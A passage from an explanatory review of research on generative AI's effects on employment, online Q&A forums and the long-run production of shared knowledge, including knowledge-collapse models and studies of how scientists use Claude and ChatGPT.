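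Contracts and staff also take time to change. A company with 100 junior employees might lose 40 a year and hire 40 replacements. If it halves its hiring, it will still have 80 junior employees after a year. The Census paper found this pattern, with an immediate drop in hiring and a gradual decline in employment. A study that follows employment for six months will show little change, and so will one that follows clients with annual contracts.

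Measuring over a longer period lets in more unrelated events. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that posts in advice communities rose 24% relative to hobby communities in 2024 and 2025, but they don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT because Google's deal with Reddit and the launch of AI Overviews fall in the same period.

Mistakes about which jobs are exposed also make substitution look smaller than it is. If AI removes 30% of exposed jobs and no others, and researchers put one job in five into the wrong group, the group labeled "exposed" loses 24% of its jobs and the other group loses 6%, so the gap is 18 percentage points instead of 30. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) tests how much the choice of exposure score matters by repeating the same analysis on the same workers with different scores. Some scores come from the logs of a single company's chatbot, so they partly reflect who uses that chatbot.

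A study can also find no effect when a real one exists. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) examines this for job studies. In one comparison it covers, AI use differed by 31 percentage points between more and less exposed occupations. If AI cut employment by 3% among the people who use it, employment in the two groups would differ by only about 0.9% (0.31 × 3%). Job surveys can easily miss a difference that small.

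### Lining up studies that disagree

Estimates of ChatGPT's effect on online questions range from a 25% fall on Stack Overflow to a 5% rise in Reddit's advice communities. Part of the disagreement comes from using different units. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Gao and Hahn that found an 8.3% fall on Reddit, but it counted posts per 10,000 members. If a community's membership grows by 9% and the number of posts stays the same, posts per member fall by 8.3%. Gao and Hahn also compared each community with itself a year earlier, so their estimate would include any general decline on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki's comparison with hobby communities removes that decline.

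The gap between Stack Overflow and Reddit remains after these corrections. Both estimates count posts and cover roughly the same six months, but people ask different questions on the two sites. Only four of the 26 Reddit advice communities deal with programming or spreadsheets, while others cover tax, pets and car repairs. ChatGPT was probably a better substitute for a programming forum than for a forum about pets.

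The job studies can be reconciled fairly easily because they measure different groups of workers at different times. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation and their employment falls by 16%, the occupation shrinks by only 1.6%. A study of all workers could miss a drop that small, so Frank and colleagues' results for overall unemployment are compatible with job losses among young workers.

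Young workers depend on new hiring, while most older ones already have jobs, so an equal cut in junior and senior hiring would reduce employment mainly among the young, even if employers had no preference for senior workers. This would explain how advertisements for junior and senior jobs could fall together, as the New York Fed found, while the loss of employment was concentrated among young workers. Iscenko and Millet favour this explanation. It accounts well for 2022 and 2023, but less well for the decline within firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues date from 2024, which was still growing in October 2025, more than two years after the last interest-rate rise.

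## What lost readers and lost jobs do to the production of knowledge

A chatbot can explain an obscure error message because a programmer once worked out the cause and posted it publicly. If people stop posting such answers, neither later programmers nor later AI models can learn from them. Replacing human answers with chatbot answers today could therefore leave people knowing less in ten years, including those who never used a chatbot.

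The argument has several steps, and researchers have tested the early ones much better than the later ones.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who publish or sell their work lose readers and buyers | Strong, including a randomised experiment on search summaries |
| They earn less money or recognition | Good for freelancers, mostly indirect for publishers and volunteers |
| Some of them stop contributing | A collapse on Stack Overflow, an unclear result for Wikipedia edits, no fall on Reddit |
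| The public record grows more slowly and goes out of date | Far fewer new answers on Stack Overflow, but no measure of what people can no longer find out |
| Later readers and AI models have worse material | Mostly an assumption |

Some indirect evidence supports the last step. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to answer a question depends on how often the relevant fact appeared in its training data. A model can probably answer questions about a bug that 500 people discussed, but may not be able to if only three people discussed it. But a chatbot that can search the web, or read and run a program's code, has other ways to find the answer.

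### When readers are also contributors

Suppose a website has a million visits a month, 60% of them from search, and one contribution for every thousand visits. If it loses 40% of its search visits, it loses 240,000 visits. If those visitors had contributed as often as everyone else, the site would lose 240 of its 1,000 monthly contributions. If they had only read, it would lose almost none. If search visitors had contributed a third as often as other visitors, it would lose about 133.

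But many regular contributors start as readers. Suppose 500 regulars write all 1,000 contributions, 5% of them quit each month, and 25 readers who first came through search replace them. With 40% fewer search visitors, only 15 join each month. Contributions would fall to 980 after a month, about 816 after a year and 600 in the long run. A study covering only the first few months would find little effect, even though the site would eventually lose 40% of its contributions.

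No published study has followed readers for long enough to show which of these cases is realistic.

### A chatbot that competes with a forum

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) use a mathematical model to show how a chatbot can leave people worse off by drawing them away from a forum. Their title, *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, refers to the finding that adding a road can make journeys slower.

In the model, people choose between the chatbot and the forum in each round. The chatbot is most useful just after its company trains it, and becomes less useful every round until the next training because its information ages. The forum is more useful when more people use it. People judge by the previous round, so the share who choose the chatbot is

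share = e^(β*C*) ÷ (e^(β*C*) + e^(β*F*))

Here *C* and *F* measure how useful the chatbot and the forum were last time, and β measures how strongly people respond to the difference.

In the paper's main example, β is 1. The chatbot is worth 3 to each user after training and half as much in each later round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. Everyone starts with the chatbot, and its company never trains it again.

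| Round | Share using the chatbot | Average benefit this round | Total benefit so far | Total with only the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

The chatbot benefits people greatly at first, but by the seventh round they would have been better off without it. By then the chatbot is out of date, and the forum is not useful because too few people have returned to it.

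In the same example, a company would earn the most by training in seven of 20 rounds instead, which would leave people better off than the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that for some other values the most profitable schedule does harm people. This can happen when an empty forum is worth so little that even a badly outdated chatbot keeps its users. They propose limiting the time between trainings.

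The model assumes that each training makes the chatbot as good as new, even if the forum has been silent for years, which makes it too optimistic. It is too pessimistic in other ways, because it leaves out competition between AI companies and chatbots' ability to look up recent pages.

Frequent training has its own risks if the AI system learns from people who have already heard its answers. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, presents another model, in which a system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve what people learn in the long run. Systems that train on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every case the model covers, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

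### Good advice and shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the best-known theory of how AI could erode human knowledge. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, from knowledge about one person's situation, such as how much risk she can take. Someone who studies before investing learns both. She studies for her own benefit, but what she learns about bonds also adds a little to her community's knowledge, for instance if she writes it up.

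Now she gets an AI adviser that knows her situation well. She studies less, which is sensible for her, since her decisions are still good. But everyone else does the same, and the community's general knowledge shrinks. It also goes out of date, because markets, diseases and software keep changing. In the model, general knowledge *X* changes from one period to the next according to

1 ÷ *X*(next) = 1 ÷ (*X* + *E*) + *s*

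where *E* is everything that people's effort adds and *s* is how fast the world changes. If *E* falls, *X* settles at a lower level.

In an invented case that follows the model's equations, a decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general part and the personal part right.

| AI adviser | Effort people put into learning | General part right | Personal part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
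| None | 100 | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| Fairly accurate | 20 | 69% | 92% | 63% |
| Very accurate | 2 | 45% | 99% | 45% |

(The case sets the variance of people's situations to 1, *s* to 0.25, the size of the community to 10 and the adviser's precision to 0, 2 and 5. The cost of effort is half its square.)

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fairly accurate adviser helps but a very accurate one does more harm than good.

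They also describe a trap in which general knowledge disappears altogether and can't recover. The trap exists only if people's effort responds very strongly to its rewards, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 5, a 10% cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by 41%, compared with 10% at the table's elasticity of 1. Below 4, a community that has any general knowledge left will rebuild it to a stable level, although better AI advice lowers that level.

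*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes five criticisms of the model: nobody has measured this elasticity, the model divides knowledge into fixed types, it assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, it resembles earlier false alarms about new technologies, and it leads to an unrealistic remedy. Under that remedy, a regulator would block AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then cap the advice's accuracy.

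The criticism about general knowledge matters most, and Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer it in an extension to their model. If AI adds some general knowledge of its own, the stock of general knowledge can't collapse completely, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. The outcome depends heavily on how much AI adds. In the invented case, if AI supplied as much general knowledge as people used to, the very accurate adviser would raise success to about 82%. The original model is therefore a better guide to fields where AI only repackages what people know than to fields where it makes discoveries.

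Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model don't overlap. In real communities, older people can teach younger people what they know. This teaching would probably slow a collapse, but it can't prevent one if each generation has fewer people who learned enough to teach.

Critics and modellers both recommend making it easier for people to pool what they learn. In the model, this always raises welfare because each person's effort helps more people. Public sites such as Stack Overflow pool knowledge in this way, so their decline weakens that safeguard and leaves people with fewer answers.

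### Answers that become more alike

Knowledge can also become narrower even if no single answer is wrong. Peterson (2025), in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, argues that language models tend to give answers from the centre of what people have written. In his example, reported by The Decoder, someone asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy", which is reasonable but leaves out other explanations.

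In Peterson's model, people choose between a cheap AI source and more expensive research of their own. *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge*, a reprint of part of Peterson's paper, explains that public knowledge in the model consists of the 100 most recent contributions. Knowledge collapses when this collection moves far from the truth, and the collapse is worse when more of the truth lies in unusual cases.

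Suppose one researcher in 20 would discover an unusual cause of inflation. If 100 people research the question independently, the chance that nobody finds it is under 1%. If 80 of them repeat a chatbot's standard answer, that chance is 36%. The result depends on AI answers being narrow and on people not noticing what is missing. The second condition may not hold, because someone who can profit from an overlooked idea has a reason to look for it.

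AI systems that search the web can narrow their own answers in the same way. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a system that retrieves AI-written articles and finds that the system's answers become less varied. Detecting and removing AI text would not fully solve this. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes the article herself, a detector will classify it as human-written, even though the list came from the model. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) adds that copied knowledge also becomes outdated, so somebody has to keep paying for new information. Its experiments used only small models, so it is more useful as an argument than as a forecast.

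### Learning by doing the easy work

People become experts partly by doing work that experts find easy. A beginner who answers simple questions on a forum or writes routine product descriptions gets practice, feedback and some income. The share of Python questions on Stack Overflow that are basic has fallen sharply, and employment of young workers has dropped in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both changes are consistent with beginners losing chances to learn, but neither is a measure of learning.

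Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which automating entry-level tasks hurts long-term growth because novices no longer pick up experts' unwritten knowledge. Each firm saves money on juniors, but the loss falls on the employers who would have hired them later.

The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 senior engineers and loses 5% of them each year. It hires ten juniors a year, and half of them become senior after five years. If it cuts junior hiring to five a year, it will still have 100 senior engineers after five years, about 89 after ten, and eventually 50. Generative AI has been in wide use for four years, so even a severe loss of training might not yet show in the number of experts.

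Most of the direct evidence comes from writing experiments and self-reports. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at recalling their own arguments. This suggests they learned less from writing, but not that they would become worse professionals. Some of the engineers in Anthropic's staff survey worried that their skills were fading, though one of their most common uses of Claude was learning how existing code works.

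Expertise still seems to matter when people use AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This doesn't prove that their knowledge made Claude more productive, because experts may bring larger tasks. If their knowledge did make Claude more productive, a shortage of experts would also make AI less useful.

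### What scientists hand over to Claude

Scientists produce much of the general knowledge that everyone else draws on, so it matters which parts of their work they give to AI. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) studied 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. About 129,000 took place in the chat service and Cowork, and the rest in Claude Code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, give these figures:

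| Activity | Share of research time | Share of chat and Cowork sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting manuscripts was the most common task in both products, at 18.6% of chat and Cowork sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. In a survey of 528 scientists, ideas and hypotheses ranked first in importance for research results, and data gathering ranked second. Relative to the time they spend on each activity, scientists use Claude least for the ones they consider most important. This is partly because much data gathering is physical work. Scientists may also develop ideas during sessions that the classifier labels as analysis.

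Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the pattern as people using AI for what it already does well. If that is right, the division of labour could change quickly as models improve.

The figures count sessions, not the amount of work that people hand over. A researcher might open ten short sessions to polish a paper and one long session in which Claude does an entire analysis. Writing would then make up 91% of her sessions, although she delegated far more of the analysis than of the writing. The logs also don't record whether a doctoral student used to do that analysis, which is what matters for training students. On 5,000 invented conversations, the classifier identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, so the broad categories in the table are more reliable than the figures for single tasks.

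OpenAI's data show a similar pattern and give more detail about ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Scientists often asked ChatGPT to suggest research directions, but when working on a particular question, they usually supplied the idea themselves. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests. These scientists had joined a plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

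### AI as a producer of knowledge

The first argument against knowledge collapse is that AI now makes discoveries itself. In 2026 AI systems solved several long-standing mathematical problems, and an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts without human answers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create real novelty in such fields. A new proof is general knowledge that anyone can use, so AI is adding to a stock that, in their main model, only people can build.

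Fields without a quick way to check results are harder. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Schwartz (2026) describes how he and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations and applied it to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections Claude found were often correct but uninteresting until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. This is a single case, but it suggests that AI discoveries can raise the demand for human expertise.

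AI also saves time on ordinary research. In *AI in Science*, a Google study (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions, which is the kind of narrowing that Peterson fears.

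Saving researchers time does not necessarily produce more knowledge. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code for two months and compared them with a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is short for a research project, so the papers may still come, but the extra projects may also stay unfinished. In the control group, 35% used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given access. The experiment therefore measures the effect of free access to one tool, which is smaller than the effect of having AI at all.

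Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that social scientists who used coding agents posted more working papers than those who didn't. The agents may not explain the difference, because researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them and may have published more anyway. The study of research sessions estimates that research output in statistics and computer science could roughly double with current AI, and rise as much as 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. It presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions.

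Private chats may also help people whom public sites served badly. Suppose 100 beginners have a programming problem. Before chatbots, ten posted a question, five got a useful answer, and the other 90 were too nervous to ask. Now all 100 ask a chatbot, and 80 solve their problem. The public record loses ten questions and five answers, but 75 more people get help. Whether society gains depends on how many later readers those five answers would have had. The web probably already has the answer to a common problem, but the loss could be large for a new one.

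A user who tells a chatbot that its third suggested fix worked gives the AI company the kind of information that used to end up on Stack Overflow. If the company trains on that conversation, its next model may improve even as the public record shrinks, but rival companies, researchers and people who search the web would not get the information. Substitution may therefore move some knowledge from public to private hands without destroying it, and no usage study has measured how much.

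Licensing could make up for some of the lost income. An AI company that pays a newspaper for its articles gives it money to hire reporters, even if fewer people visit its site. This works less well for volunteers. Taitler and Ben-Porat note that Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI in 2024, but such a deal pays the site's owner. It doesn't pay the people who write the answers or bring back the readers they have lost.
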